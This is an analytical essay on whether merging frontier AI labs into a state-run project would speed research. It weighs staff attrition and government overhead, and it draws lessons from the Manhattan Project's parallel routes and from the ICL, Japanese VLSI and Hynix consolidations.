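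The formula for research speed gives a rough estimate of how many researchers a project could lose and still match the leader. If the exponents for researchers and compute add up to one, doubling both doubles the speed. A project with 3.5 times the leader's compute and the same number of researchers would then slow to the leader's speed if it lost 61% of them (with a compute exponent of 0.43) or 71% (with 0.5). Losing nine-tenths, the share that signed at OpenAI, would leave it at 46% to 59% of the leader's speed.

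The other four firms' staff would give the project more room, but the formula treats all researchers as equal. Losing the few dozen who know how to run a very large training job would hurt much more than losing the same number of other researchers, and they are the people rivals try hardest to hire.

### Staff reactions to government work in 2026

No frontier developer's employees have had to decide whether to work under state control, but many have reacted to military contracts. In April 2026 Google agreed that the Pentagon could use Gemini for any lawful purpose, including on its classified networks. Over 580 Google staff, including senior researchers at DeepMind, signed an open letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, resigned in June and named the deal as the trigger. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that several employees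 have publicly given the deal as their reason for resigning. In May some DeepMind staff in London began campaigning for union recognition, which Google has declined to grant voluntarily.

Only about 0.3% of Google's roughly 190,000 employees signed, though the share was surely higher among DeepMind researchers. Many employees hardly noticed the deal, according to Nolan. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon made similar agreements, and nothing like the OpenAI revolt of 2023 followed.

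State control of a whole laboratory would be a bigger change than a defense contract. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon responded by labeling it a supply-chain risk. Some Anthropic staff joined because of such commitments, and a national project might not retain them. The Cairo Review predicts that if employees revolted against defense work, policymakers would look for legal tools rather than wait for the market to settle the matter, but the law can control contracts and chips more easily than people.

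The same essay applies this argument to China, where the state has far more power over firms. According to the essay, a nationalized laboratory could lose its best researchers, slow its work and answer mainly to bureaucratic reporting lines. It could then fall behind "even if it enjoys privileged access to state compute".

### What state overhead could cost

In 2024 the fastest 90% of top-secret clearances took around eight months from application to decision. A project could prepare its joint training run during that time, so the wait needn't delay the run by eight months. But staff couldn't see the most sensitive work until they were cleared, and some would never be cleared.

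The US government rarely grants clearances to people who aren't citizens, and never at the top-secret level. The think tank MacroPolo studied who wrote the papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top researchers working at American institutions, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Many of the foreign-educated have since become citizens, so these figures don't measure the share a project would lose, but they suggest that a strict citizenship rule would exclude a large part of the field.

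The government's standard pay scale stops just short of $200,000 a year. Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The scale wouldn't apply if the researchers worked for a contractor, as staff do at most of the national laboratories. On contracts that repay a firm's costs, the government covered at most about $650,000 of one person's annual pay in 2024, though agencies can make exceptions for scientists and engineers. A joint venture could also let the firms keep paying their own staff.

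In 2018, the Pentagon asked for bids on a cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It chose Microsoft in 2019, Amazon sued, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in 2021. It signed the replacement contracts in December 2022, more than four years after the first request. This delay was unusually long, and newer kinds of agreement are much quicker. But if chip stocks are growing fourfold a year, a one-year delay in buying chips outweighs the 11 months that pooling gains.

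Large organizations also make thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, which experiments to run and how to fix a failing job. With five separate firms, the best-run one determines how fast the frontier advances. If differences in management alone gave firms' research speeds a standard deviation of 20%, the fastest of five would on average be about 23% faster than the mean. A merged project with average management would lose that advantage.

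None of this is likely to cancel the whole advantage by itself. With 3.5 times the compute, research would move 1.7 to 1.9 times as fast, so overhead would have to cut the project's productivity by 41 to 47% to bring it back to the leader's speed. A 20% cut would still remove a large part of the gain, and the loss would last as long as the project, while the project's lead in chips might shrink.

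### Why staff might join anyway

Leopold Aschenbrenner expected researchers to accept a national project because they would see what was at stake. If they believed that China was close to a decisive lead, or that a private firm could not protect its models from spies, they might see a secure government site as the responsible place to work. Physicists accepted severe restrictions for similar reasons during the Second World War.

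Researchers also want access to the best models and the most chips, and a merged project would have both. If Jumper did move to Anthropic for the science, people like him might choose a project with several times any firm's compute, even for less money. A merger of all five firms would also prevent researchers from leaving for OpenAI or Anthropic, as Google staff did in 2026, because both firms would be part of it. People could still leave for startups, universities or laboratories abroad, and Dean and his co-founders had little trouble finding an alternative to Google.

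Some researchers may prefer a public employer. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, has hired senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind on salaries far below what those firms pay. This shows that public purpose can attract some good people, but the institute is small and doesn't train frontier models, so it isn't evidence that a public project could retain several thousand. The institute also hires non-citizens for many roles, and an American project that required top-secret clearance would have to turn most of them away.

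## The Manhattan Project's parallel routes and rival research bets

Even if a pooled project kept all its researchers, one leadership would choose which ideas to fund, whereas five firms now choose separately. People who favor such concentration often cite the Manhattan Project, and the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). But the leaders of the original project paid for several competing solutions to each of their main problems, and two that they had ranked low helped make the bombs.

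### Several routes to the same material

An atomic bomb needs atoms that split when a neutron hits them and release more neutrons, which split more atoms. In 1941 two materials looked suitable, but nobody had produced either in bulk. One was uranium-235, which makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium and is hard to separate because its atoms are only slightly lighter than the rest. The other was plutonium, which forms inside a nuclear reactor.

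Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw the early work, didn't know which production method would succeed. In the spring of 1942 Conant wrote that five methods looked equally promising, three for enriching uranium and two for making plutonium. He warned that dropping some of them could mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) quotes the letter. Officials expected each method to cost about $100 million, according to *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011). In May a committee recommended pushing ahead with all of them because it couldn't identify a front-runner, according to Gosling's official history for the Energy Department.

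General Leslie Groves took charge of the project for the Army in September 1942. He hired companies and universities to do most of the work, and the companies kept their owners and their other business. DuPont, for example, built the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State. In October scientists gave Groves an estimate of how much material a bomb would need, but said it was correct only to within a factor of ten, so he had to plan for anything from a tenth of that amount to ten times as much.

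According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the project's Military Policy Committee decided on November 12, 1942 to pursue three routes to bomb material at full scale without building pilot plants first. Gaseous diffusion forced uranium gas through a porous barrier, which the lighter atoms cross slightly more easily. Electromagnetic separation used magnets to bend beams of uranium atoms, the lighter ones more sharply. The third route produced plutonium in reactors. By the spring of 1944 neither uranium method had enriched uranium enough for a bomb, so Groves added a fourth route, thermal diffusion, which separates the atoms in columns that are hot on one side and cold on the other.

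The costs in the table run to the end of 1945 and come from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*.

| Route | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | $512 million | Began producing in January 1945; did the middle stage of enrichment |
| Electromagnetic separation | $478 million | Did the last stage of enrichment for the Hiroshima bomb |
| Thermal diffusion | $16 million | Added in 1944; did the first, slight enrichment |
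| Plutonium at Hanford | $390 million | Supplied the Nagasaki bomb |

These four routes took 74% of the project's $1.89 billion. The Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, which designed the bombs, took 4%.

In hindsight, plutonium alone would have been enough. The plutonium bomb was tested successfully on July 16, 1945, three weeks before the uranium bomb fell on Hiroshima. Abandoning the uranium route in 1942 would have saved at least $1 billion and hardly delayed the first bomb. But a year before the test, the plutonium route had looked close to failure.

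### The plutonium gun fails

The simplest bomb design was a gun that fires one piece of uranium or plutonium into another, making a mass large enough for an explosive chain reaction. Los Alamos put most of its early effort into a plutonium gun and expected a uranium version to need only minor changes. A small group worked on a backup called implosion, in which explosives around a plutonium core squeeze it until the chain reaction starts. The laboratory gave implosion a low priority, according to the Department of Energy.

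In April 1944 Los Alamos received its first plutonium from a reactor. Its atoms split spontaneously five times as often as those in earlier samples, because long exposure in a reactor turns some of the plutonium into a less stable form. In a gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of plutonium into another, the extra neutrons would start the chain reaction before the pieces had fully met, and the bomb would fizzle. After three months of measurements, the laboratory stopped work on the plutonium gun on July 17.

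Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, reorganized it within two weeks and moved most of its resources to implosion. He kept the gun program ready to restart within a month in case the measurements were wrong. Implosion needed symmetry that no one had achieved with explosives, and some scientists doubted it was possible. The test succeeded one day short of a year after the laboratory gave up the gun program. It would probably have taken longer without the earlier backup work, which included the mathematician John von Neumann's suggestion for a faster and more even implosion.

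### Nelson's argument for parallel research

The economist Richard Nelson modeled this kind of hedging mathematically at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the US Air Force. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson 1959) favors parallel projects when the advance sought is large, when nobody knows which approach is best, and when prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. It uses the atomic bomb as an illustration. Nelson published the argument as a journal article in 1961, with a fighter aircraft as the worked example.

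In the example, a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of showing that the design is good, in which case finishing the aircraft costs another $50 million and takes 20 months. Otherwise finishing costs $100 million and takes 50 months. With one prototype, the expected cost in millions is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = 90. With two, the chance that both disappoint is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, and the expected cost is 20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100 = 88. The second prototype therefore cuts the expected cost by $2 million and the expected time by about seven months.

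| Plan | Expected cost | Expected months | Cost if each month of delay costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 | $148.0 million |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 | $137.3 million |
| Four at once | $96.5 million | 43.9 | $140.4 million |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 | $146.1 million |

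Nelson assumed that delay would cost $1 million, which makes three prototypes the best choice. He concluded that people should hesitate before "damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts".

The last row of the table comes from Scherer, who objects that Nelson ignored the option of building prototypes in sequence and stopping at the first good one. That plan is the cheapest but also the slowest, and with these numbers it is best only if a month's delay costs less than about half a million dollars. Groves was fighting a war, so he had good reason to build in parallel.

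AI research meets Nelson's conditions at the small scale, where an experiment may cost a tiny fraction of a final run. Final runs do not, because five firms training similar models at hundreds of millions of dollars each are duplicating the expensive stage. By Nelson's logic, a merged project would keep many small teams on different ideas and pay for only a few large runs.

### Five teams with a one-in-five chance

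If five teams each have an independent 20% chance of finding the same advance, all five fail 0.8^5 = 33% of the time, so at least one succeeds 67% of the time.

Rival firms are never fully independent, since methods spread between them within months. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, point out that many of the possible ways to attack a problem are public knowledge, even in applied research. A simple way to model this is to assume that, with probability c, all five teams follow the same approach and succeed or fail together. The rest of the time they are independent:

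chance of at least one success = c × 0.20 + (1 − c) × 0.67

| Chance that all five follow one approach (c) | Chance of at least one success | Equivalent number of independent teams |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 5 |
| 25% | 55% | 3.6 |
| 50% | 44% | 2.6 |
| 75% | 32% | 1.7 |
| 100% | 20% | 1 |

On average, one team succeeds in every row, but when the teams are alike, they either all succeed or all fail.

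A single program can also fund different approaches. If it funded three independent ones, each with a 20% chance of success, at least one would succeed 49% of the time, compared with 44% for five firms with c at 50%. With two approaches, the figure would be 36%. If it funded only one, the extra money would have to raise that approach's chance from 20% to 44% to match the firms.

### Who found reasoning models

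Reasoning models are a good test of how independent the AI firms' bets are, because their release dates are public. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, on September 12, 2024. The Chinese developer DeepSeek previewed its reasoning model ten weeks later, and Google followed in December. DeepSeek published its method and the full model, R1, in January 2025. xAI and Anthropic released theirs in February, about five months after OpenAI. Meta's Llama 4 came out in April without a reasoning version.

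DeepSeek had probably been working on something similar already, since ten weeks is very little time to start from nothing. Much of the groundwork was public. Google researchers reported in January 2022 that language models solve more problems when they write out intermediate steps, and two months later a team from Stanford and Google described training a model on its own correct solutions. DeepSeek had published a reinforcement learning method for math in February 2024.

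This suggests that the firms' bets overlapped a lot, and that without OpenAI the advance would have come somewhat later, perhaps by less than a year. The release dates aren't conclusive, though, because rivals learned from o1 that the approach worked and would then have put more people and chips into it. OpenAI had also been working on the approach for some time. Reuters reported in November 2023 that some staff saw an internal project called Q*, which could solve grade-school math problems, as a possible breakthrough.

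A single American program would probably have funded reasoning research at a small scale. The early experiments were cheap, and OpenAI's leadership funded such research while also preparing GPT-4.5, its largest pre-training run. It is less clear that a merged leadership would have scaled the idea up as early. In 2023 the best evidence still favored more pre-training, and a project created to train a larger model would have had a strong reason to put its best engineers on pre-training. Google had published some of the main ideas and had plenty of chips, but it wasn't the first to release a reasoning model.

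If an American project had passed over the idea, DeepSeek might still have pursued it, and the project would then have been copying a Chinese rival.

The two bets could also be combined. Reinforcement learning starts from a pre-trained model, much as the electromagnetic plant started from uranium that the other plants had partly enriched. Lenfle finds that Groves could combine his uranium processes because they all produced the same substance at different levels of enrichment. AI methods combine less cleanly. In small experiments, their gains did not fully multiply when the methods were used together.

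### One leadership's advantages and blind spots

Firms rarely publish their failures, so five of them may each pay to test the same bad idea. A merged project would pay for that test once, share the result and spend the other four budgets on other ideas. If each approach independently has a 20% chance of working, five firms that all follow the same one have a 20% chance of success, while spreading their budgets over five approaches raises the chance that at least one works to 67%. A single program that deliberately kept its teams on different approaches could therefore do better than competing firms.

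The Manhattan Project's central management could make large bets, such as spending over a quarter of the project's money on a gaseous diffusion plant that produced nothing until 1945. It could also move people quickly when a route failed, as Oppenheimer did in 1944. Lenfle considers such powerful central management indispensable to running parallel routes. At Los Alamos, a weekly meeting of the scientific staff also kept specialists informed of one another's work.

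A single leadership could end a weak-looking route too early, with nobody else to continue it. This nearly happened to thermal diffusion. Bush and Conant concluded in 1942 that it would take too long, and in early 1943 a committee also decided against using it for the first stages of enrichment.

Thermal diffusion survived because the physicist Philip Abelson was developing it for the Navy, which President Roosevelt had excluded from the Manhattan Project. According to the Department of Energy's *The Navy and Thermal Diffusion*, Oppenheimer suggested in April 1944 that the project use Abelson's slightly enriched uranium to feed the electromagnetic plant. Groves then had a contractor build 2,142 columns, compared with 100 in Abelson's own plant. Lenfle thinks that combining the processes very probably saved the uranium route. That may be too strong, since by one estimate the thermal diffusion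 plant sped up production of the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb by only about a week.

The project also gave up the centrifuge, which spins uranium gas so that the heavier atoms collect at the outside. In late 1941 scientists thought it more advanced than gaseous diffusion. A year later, according to the Department of Energy's *Centrifuges*, experimental machines were achieving only 60% of the predicted separation, and vibration was damaging the full-size model. Groves and Conant left it out of the full-scale program, though limited research continued until January 1944. Reed's *Centrifugation and the Manhattan Project* finds from Army documents that by then pilot units were enriching uranium almost as much as theory predicted. Centrifuges later replaced gaseous diffusion because they are far more efficient. Dropping them was reasonable for a project that needed a bomb within two or three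 years, but it would have been a mistake in a longer program.

A merged AI project could protect weaker ideas by letting its teams compete, and Davidson and Hadshar expect some racing between teams to continue inside a single project. But if the leadership cut a team's budget, that team could not turn to a rival firm or a new investor, as researchers can now.

### Where the comparison fails

Physics defined the Manhattan Project's goal. Its scientists were very unsure how much material a bomb needed, but they knew that a chain reaction was possible in principle, and one test could show whether a design worked. AI research has no such defined goal, and it is harder to say when a route has failed because a method that adds little to this year's model may be important in a later one.

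The project also had only one customer, the US government, and no commercial competitors. AI firms sell to millions of people who can switch to a rival, and the firms learn from those choices which of their bets worked. Gibbons quotes two experts who see nothing in the nuclear world comparable to releasing a powerful, improvable technology to the public. A national project that stopped selling its models would lose this evidence from customers and have to judge its bets through its own tests.

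Groves could pay for overlapping plants because the president gave him almost unlimited resources and he thought time mattered more than money. An AI project in peacetime would have to defend its budget to Congress every year, and the routes that look weakest would be the easiest to cut.

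## Computer and chip makers merged at a government's urging

Britain, Japan and South Korea each pushed rival computer or chip makers to combine while the firms were still selling products against foreign competitors. Unlike the Manhattan Project, these firms had paying customers to keep. The firms merged completely in Britain and South Korea, while those in Japan stayed separate and shared a research program.

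| | Britain, 1968 | Japan, 1976–80 | South Korea, 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State's aim | Keep a British computer maker alive against IBM | Catch up with IBM's next computers | Cut debt and duplicate factories |
| Instrument | Grants and a shareholding | Repayable loans | Pressure through the banks |
| What the firms pooled | Whole companies | About 100 researchers and part of the cost | Two memory-chip businesses |
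| Time lost | Perhaps two to three years | Half a year | Hard to separate from a debt crisis |
| Ten years after the start | Growing, but about three years behind IBM | Japanese firms led the world in memory chips | Second in the world, but creditors couldn't sell it |

### Britain: one company with three product lines

In March 1968 the minister of technology, Anthony Wedgwood Benn, announced that International Computers and Tabulators and the computer business of English Electric would merge to form International Computers Limited (ICL). The Labour government's interventionist industrial policy was then at its peak, according to *The Industrial Reorganisation Corporation and the 1968 reorganisation of British manufacturing* (2019). Benn wanted Britain to keep an independent computer industry. He told Parliament that ICL would be only 5% of IBM's size (Hansard, 1968).

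The state promised £17 million over five years. Of this, £13.5 million was a grant for research and development, and the rest bought 10.5% of the shares. The government would appoint one director but stay out of daily management.

The Computer History Museum's *International Computers and Tabulators, Ltd. (ICT)* attributes the merger to government pressure, but the firms had reasons of their own. English Electric had lost a lot of money on its latest computers and wanted to withdraw from direct involvement in the business. Some people at ICT thought the British industry had to combine to survive the 1970s. According to a 1989 history in ICL's house journal, the *ICL Technical Journal*, the government tipped the balance by offering a grant of £25 to £30 million. It then gave about half of that, which covered 15% of the roughly £90 million ICL expected to spend on research and development between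 1968 and 1973.

The merger didn't make ICT, the leading British computer maker, much bigger. According to Abram's *ICL a British flagship*, ICT had about twice as many employees as English Electric's computer business, so the pooling factor, measured by staff, would be only about 1.5.

The two firms' computers were incompatible. ICT's 1900 series stored each character in six bits, while English Electric's System 4 used eight and was compatible with IBM's machines, which did the same. Customers had written programs for one range or the other and would have had to convert them to switch. ICL therefore promised to keep making both ranges, and to sell a third that it had inherited from another British maker, Elliott. It also promised a new range for the 1970s that customers of both main ranges could move to easily. The same research budget had to pay for the new range and for improvements to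 the old ones.

In January 1969 ICL set up a planning group of about 60 people to choose the design of the new range, partly to stop rival factions from deciding the matter by strength of feeling. The group compared seven options. Building on System 4 had a very strong technical case because it already existed, and former English Electric staff supported it. But ICL didn't want to be compatible with IBM, and in May its board chose a completely new design that combined ideas from several sources. The 1989 history, published in the company's own journal, calls the result "masterly", though it is frank about what happened next.

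ICL was short of money and lost almost all of 1970 looking for partners, including Control Data in the United States and CII, the French national computer company. Each negotiation meant revising the design to fit the other company's standards, and none produced a deal. A recession in the computer industry followed, and ICL laid off more than 3,000 workers in the first half of 1971. A new Conservative government at first refused to help but eventually lent £40 million, which ICL was to repay out of profits above an agreed level. ICL's profits never reached that level, so it repaid nothing.

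ICL delivered the first computer of the new 2900 series in December 1974, more than six years after the merger. The mid-sized models took longer, and one that ICL had planned to announce in 1975 reached its first customer in June 1978. Most of the delay came from the operating systems, the software that runs a computer's other programs. ICL was writing two at once, and the one for mid-sized machines gave less than half the performance of IBM's equivalent.

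Some of that time would have passed without a merger, because both firms would have had to develop new computers in the 1970s. IBM took a little over three years from its plan for the System/360 in December 1961 to the first deliveries. ICL took almost six from the start of planning, two to three years longer. But IBM was far richer, and the recession and the failed talks caused part of the delay, so integration alone probably added less than that.

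The best evidence that overlapping products caused much of the trouble is another ICL merger. In 1976 ICL bought the international business of Singer Business Machines, which made small computers and shop terminals, and integrated it in about six months. The 1989 history notes that Singer's products complemented ICL's, whereas English Electric's had overlapped with them.

### What happened to ICL

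In the late 1970s ICL was growing by about 20% a year, according to Abram. The government helped through its policy of buying its larger computers from ICL, which some of the officials who had to use them resented. In 1978 ICL's planners thought the company was about three years behind IBM in important parts of processor technology. In January 1979 IBM launched a mid-range series that gave four times as much performance for the money as the machines it replaced. By the start of 1981, ICL was forecasting a loss of £50 million for the year.

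Margaret Thatcher's Conservative government opposed industrial subsidies but still rescued the company, because the state depended on the single national supplier it had helped create. Hansard's *International Computers Ltd* records the industry secretary, Sir Keith Joseph, explaining the decision in March 1981. Some 20 departments used more than £300 million worth of ICL equipment for defense, tax collection, social security and other work, and losing the supplier would have been very expensive. The government therefore guaranteed up to £200 million of bank loans for two years.

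ICL repaid the loans, and the guarantee cost taxpayers nothing. But the government insisted on new managers. By November they were making major redundancies, according to a written answer in Hansard (1981). The workforce fell from 33,000 in 1980 to about 20,000 in 1985. The new managers found that large computers brought in about a third of sales but used two-thirds of research spending, so they cut the 2900 range to two processors and one operating system. They also arranged to use chips from the Japanese company Fujitsu, which had better technology than IBM. The telecommunications firm STC bought ICL in 1984, and Fujitsu was the sole owner by 1998. The ICL name disappeared in 2002.

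Politicians disagreed about what caused ICL's crisis. Labour's John Garrett blamed the strong pound, high interest rates and weak demand at home. Joseph replied that other firms faced the same conditions. Ian Lloyd, a Conservative, said specialists widely believed that a company of ICL's size was unlikely to thrive if it competed in every kind of computer. Lloyd's explanation fits the later recovery best, since ICL improved after it made fewer kinds of machine and bought its most advanced chips from another company.

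Size mattered in this market because each firm had to recover the cost of its designs and software from its own sales. But merging two small firms still left ICL far smaller than IBM, and belonging to a large company didn't guarantee success either. The American companies General Electric and RCA sold their computer businesses in 1970 and 1971. Amdahl, a new American company, succeeded by selling machines that ran IBM's software at twice the performance for the price. It avoided the cost of developing its own range of software, the cost that overwhelmed ICL. Amdahl also got its chips from Fujitsu, so it benefited from a larger firm's scale without merging with it.

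The French government also tried to build a national computer industry, launching the Plan Calcul in 1966 after General Electric had taken control of the country's leading computer maker, Machines Bull. It merged several smaller businesses into CII, which later negotiated with ICL, and supported the company with subsidies and public orders. CII remained dependent on that support, and in 1975 the government agreed to merge it with the American-controlled Honeywell-Bull. ICL stayed independent for longer, but neither merger produced a firm that could match IBM. The two cases aren't fully independent evidence, since both firms faced the same competitor.

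### Japan: a shared laboratory

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) also tried to consolidate its computer makers. *From Imitation to Innovation* (Sakakibara, 1983) describes how MITI pushed six of them into three pairs in 1971. The partners didn't cooperate closely in production or sales, and Hitachi and Fujitsu had particular trouble with each other. All six remained largely independent.

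In 1975 leaders of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party wanted to try again, having heard that IBM was planning a "future system", a new kind of computer built with very large scale integration (VLSI), which puts far more components on each chip. One of them, Tomisaburo Hashimoto, said that Japan had too many computer makers to cope with IBM. The companies resisted, and MITI itself doubted that a massive joint effort would work. They settled on a four-year program that included a joint laboratory. IBM had dropped its future system in 1975, but the Japanese firms kept trying to match it.

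The project ran from March 1976 to March 1980, with five members: Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba. About 100 researchers, most on loan from the firms, worked in the joint laboratory on common problems, such as drawing finer circuit patterns with electron beams and making purer silicon. Two other laboratories, each serving a group of firms, did the more applied work. They were scattered among the companies and exchanged little information. Most of the research took place in the members' own laboratories, according to the National Academies' *"Hybrid" Organizations*.

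According to METI, MITI's successor, the members went on competing in products, and the organizers limited the shared research to subjects on which the firms weren't competing. They still argued for half a year over where to put the joint laboratory before putting it in a wing of NEC's research center.

Sources disagree about how much of the project the state funded. Sakakibara puts the total at 70 billion yen, or $288 million, of which the state lent 30 billion (43%) without interest. METI's figures are 73 billion yen in total and 29 billion from the state (40%). The National Academies chapter gives the state's share as 60%, but by METI's count the firms paid 60%, so the two shares may have been swapped. CSIS's *Japan's Semiconductor Industrial Policy from the 1970s to Today* puts the government's contribution at $300 million, which is close to the whole budget. METI's figure for the state's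 contribution is probably the safest. The firms were supposed to repay the government once they made profits from the technology.

The project was large by Japanese standards, but American firms spent comparable sums. Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, was reportedly spending $117 million on VLSI, compared with an average of $72 million a year for the Japanese project. The head of Texas Instruments said his company could afford such a program alone.

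The members applied for more than 1,000 patents, about half of them from the joint laboratory. Only 16% of the applications came from researchers at different companies working together, while 25% came from colleagues at the same company and 58% had a single inventor. Yasuo Tarui, who ran the laboratory, thought the 16% showed significant interaction between rivals. It also shows that much of the work was done separately, even when researchers shared a building.

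The clearest result was better manufacturing equipment. About 50 other companies, including Canon and Olympus, worked with the joint laboratory on experimental machines. Foreign suppliers had 70 to 80% of the Japanese market for chip-making equipment when the project started and about 50% in 1980. Tarui, who was not a neutral judge, said that Japan had caught up with IBM and overtaken it in a few areas, such as electron-beam patterning.

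### How much the VLSI project caused

By 1986 Japanese firms made most of the world's memory chips, and in 1988 they made about half of all semiconductor sales. American companies complained that the Japanese government had targeted their industry, and MITI agreed in January 1980 to license the project's patents to them. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation* calls the project highly successful, and CSIS credits Japanese industrial policy with helping firms gain market share.

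The timing makes it unlikely that the project caused most of the rise. By 1979 Japanese companies already had about 40% of the world market for 16-kilobit memory chips, which they had begun developing before the joint laboratory could have contributed much. American makers had cut investment in the recession of the mid-1970s and couldn't meet demand when it recovered. Japanese firms also had cheap loans, a home market that foreigners found hard to enter, and a separate VLSI program at NTT, the national telephone company. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan credits NTT's program with leading the development of what became the industry's main type of memory.

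After Japan's chip industry slumped in the 1990s, the government launched a series of consortia modeled on the VLSI project (Fujimura 2009, *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan*). Japan's share of world chip sales kept falling and was about a tenth by 2019. The market had changed since the 1970s, when the firms knew what they had to catch up with and had the money to build factories as soon as the research worked. In the 1990s they were defending a lead against Korean rivals and against American firms that had moved into more profitable kinds of chip.

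The project probably helped Japanese firms get better production equipment sooner, but most of their success came from how much they invested in factories and how well they ran them. This is a judgment about likely causes, because no one can observe what the five firms would have done without the project.

### South Korea: Hyundai and LG

The Korean government forced a merger in the late 1990s because it thought the country had too many chip factories. During the Asian financial crisis of 1997, several of Korea's big conglomerates collapsed under their debts. The new president, Kim Dae-jung, pressed the survivors to swap businesses so that each would concentrate on fewer industries, a program known as the "Big Deal". Samsung, Hyundai and LG all made DRAM, the main working memory in computers, and officials wanted Hyundai and LG to combine their DRAM businesses.

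Neither company wanted to give up control. In December 1998 the consulting firm Arthur D. Little recommended that Hyundai run the merged business. LG rejected the report, and its banks threatened to cut off credit. In January 1999 LG's chairman gave in after meeting the president. Hyundai paid about 2.6 trillion won (roughly $2 billion) for LG's business, took on its debts and completed the merger in October.

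The merger was meant to reduce the conglomerates' debt, but it concentrated that debt in one company just before the memory chip market collapsed. The price of a standard memory chip fell by more than four-fifths between mid-2000 and late 2001. The merged company, which had taken the name Hynix and was leaving the Hyundai group, owed well over $5 billion and lost about 5 trillion won in 2001.

The banks, several of them state-owned, postponed repayments and exchanged much of the debt for shares. They also tried to sell Hynix's memory business to its American rival Micron, but Hynix's board rejected the deal in April 2002. In 2003 the United States and the European Union, which regarded the rescue as a state subsidy, imposed duties of about 44% and 35% respectively on Hynix's memory chips. Hynix could afford little new equipment, so its engineers adapted older machines to make newer chips.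 The company made a large profit in 2004, and the creditors ended their special supervision in 2005.

Ten years after the merger, Hynix was the world's second-largest maker of DRAM, behind Samsung. It had around a fifth of the market, roughly the combined share of Hyundai and LG in 1999. The creditors still controlled it, and their latest attempt to sell it failed in November 2009. SK Telecom, a Korean mobile phone company, bought a controlling stake in 2012, and the firm became SK Hynix.

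Its great success came even later. In 2013 SK Hynix introduced high-bandwidth memory, stacks of DRAM that sit beside a processor and feed it data very quickly, which AI chips need in large amounts. In the first quarter of 2025 SK Hynix led the DRAM market with a 36% share, ahead of Samsung, and for the year it earned an operating profit of 47 trillion won on sales of 97 trillion.

The government of 1999 can hardly be credited with this, because nobody then knew that AI would need so much fast memory. The merger may have helped by giving one company enough factories to spread its development costs. But a Japanese merger in the same market that year suggests that size alone wasn't enough.

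NEC and Hitachi combined their DRAM businesses in 1999 to form a company that became Elpida, which took over Mitsubishi's in 2003. Like Hynix, Elpida combined the resources of several experienced makers, and it received public support during the slump of 2009. It went bankrupt in 2012, and Micron bought it the next year. A strong yen made Elpida's chips expensive abroad, while a weak won helped Hynix. Hynix had been through a debt crisis a decade earlier, when its creditors chose to wait.

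Hynix owed much of its recovery to the exit of competitors, which the Korean merger hadn't caused, and to bankers who kept it alive until then. Qimonda, a large German maker, went bankrupt in 2009, and after Micron absorbed Elpida, three companies made nearly all the world's DRAM. With fewer sellers, prices no longer fell as far in each downturn.

### Sharing research and merging firms

The companies that merged to form ICL had to decide which computers to keep. They put off the decision by keeping every range, and then spent years paying for all of them. Hyundai had less of this problem when it bought LG's chip business, because DRAM chips follow common standards and a computer maker can usually replace one company's chip with another's. But Hyundai took on LG's debts along with its factories. The Japanese firms in the VLSI project avoided both problems because each kept its own products,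 factories and customers, and a firm could ignore the project's results if it disliked them.

The Japanese arrangement also kept several competitors in the market. When the researchers went back to their companies in 1980, each of the five firms could use what they had learned in its own way. Britain merged its two main computer makers and had to rescue the merged company when its choices went wrong. Korea's chip industry could have survived the loss of Hynix because the country still had Samsung.

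The shared laboratory had weaknesses too. Rival firms don't readily lend their best people, and observers cited in the National Academies chapter thought a short-term goal like catching up with IBM made them especially hard to attract. A laboratory that avoids subjects on which its members compete also leaves out much of their most valuable knowledge. Merged firms can share everything, at least once they have agreed on a common design.

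The proposal closest to the VLSI project is for AI firms to stay independent but set aside some of their chips for a joint training run. The Japanese project was tolerable to its members because it stopped before the product stage, but a joint final run would produce a finished model, which is what the AI firms sell. They would have to agree on who could offer it to customers and whether each could go on training a rival model.

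Joint work on earlier stages would be easier to arrange. The firms could share methods for keeping very large runs going when chips fail, or for linking distant data centers, and then train their models separately. That would avoid some duplicated research, but it wouldn't allow a larger run than the biggest firm could do alone.

### Why none of them wanted one large machine

The British and Korean mergers were meant to spread fixed costs over more sales. A computer maker pays for a design once, so the cost per computer falls as it sells more. A chip maker can likewise spread the cost of developing a new generation over the output of several factories. But ICL didn't need all its workers to build one computer, and Hynix didn't need all its factories to make one chip, whereas a pooled training run would use the combined resources for a single, larger product. The mergers are therefore useful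 evidence about the cost of combining rival firms, but almost no evidence about the benefit of a much larger run.

Benn had told Parliament that ICL's research program would include a large computer system, because the government intended to order some. In 1969 ICL canceled the most powerful model it had planned for the 1900 series in favor of a new design, Project 52, that would be several times as fast. But it thought the machine too expensive to develop unless the government guaranteed to buy at least ten, and Project 52 never got much beyond a paper design. The merged company kept the machines it could sell in larger numbers.

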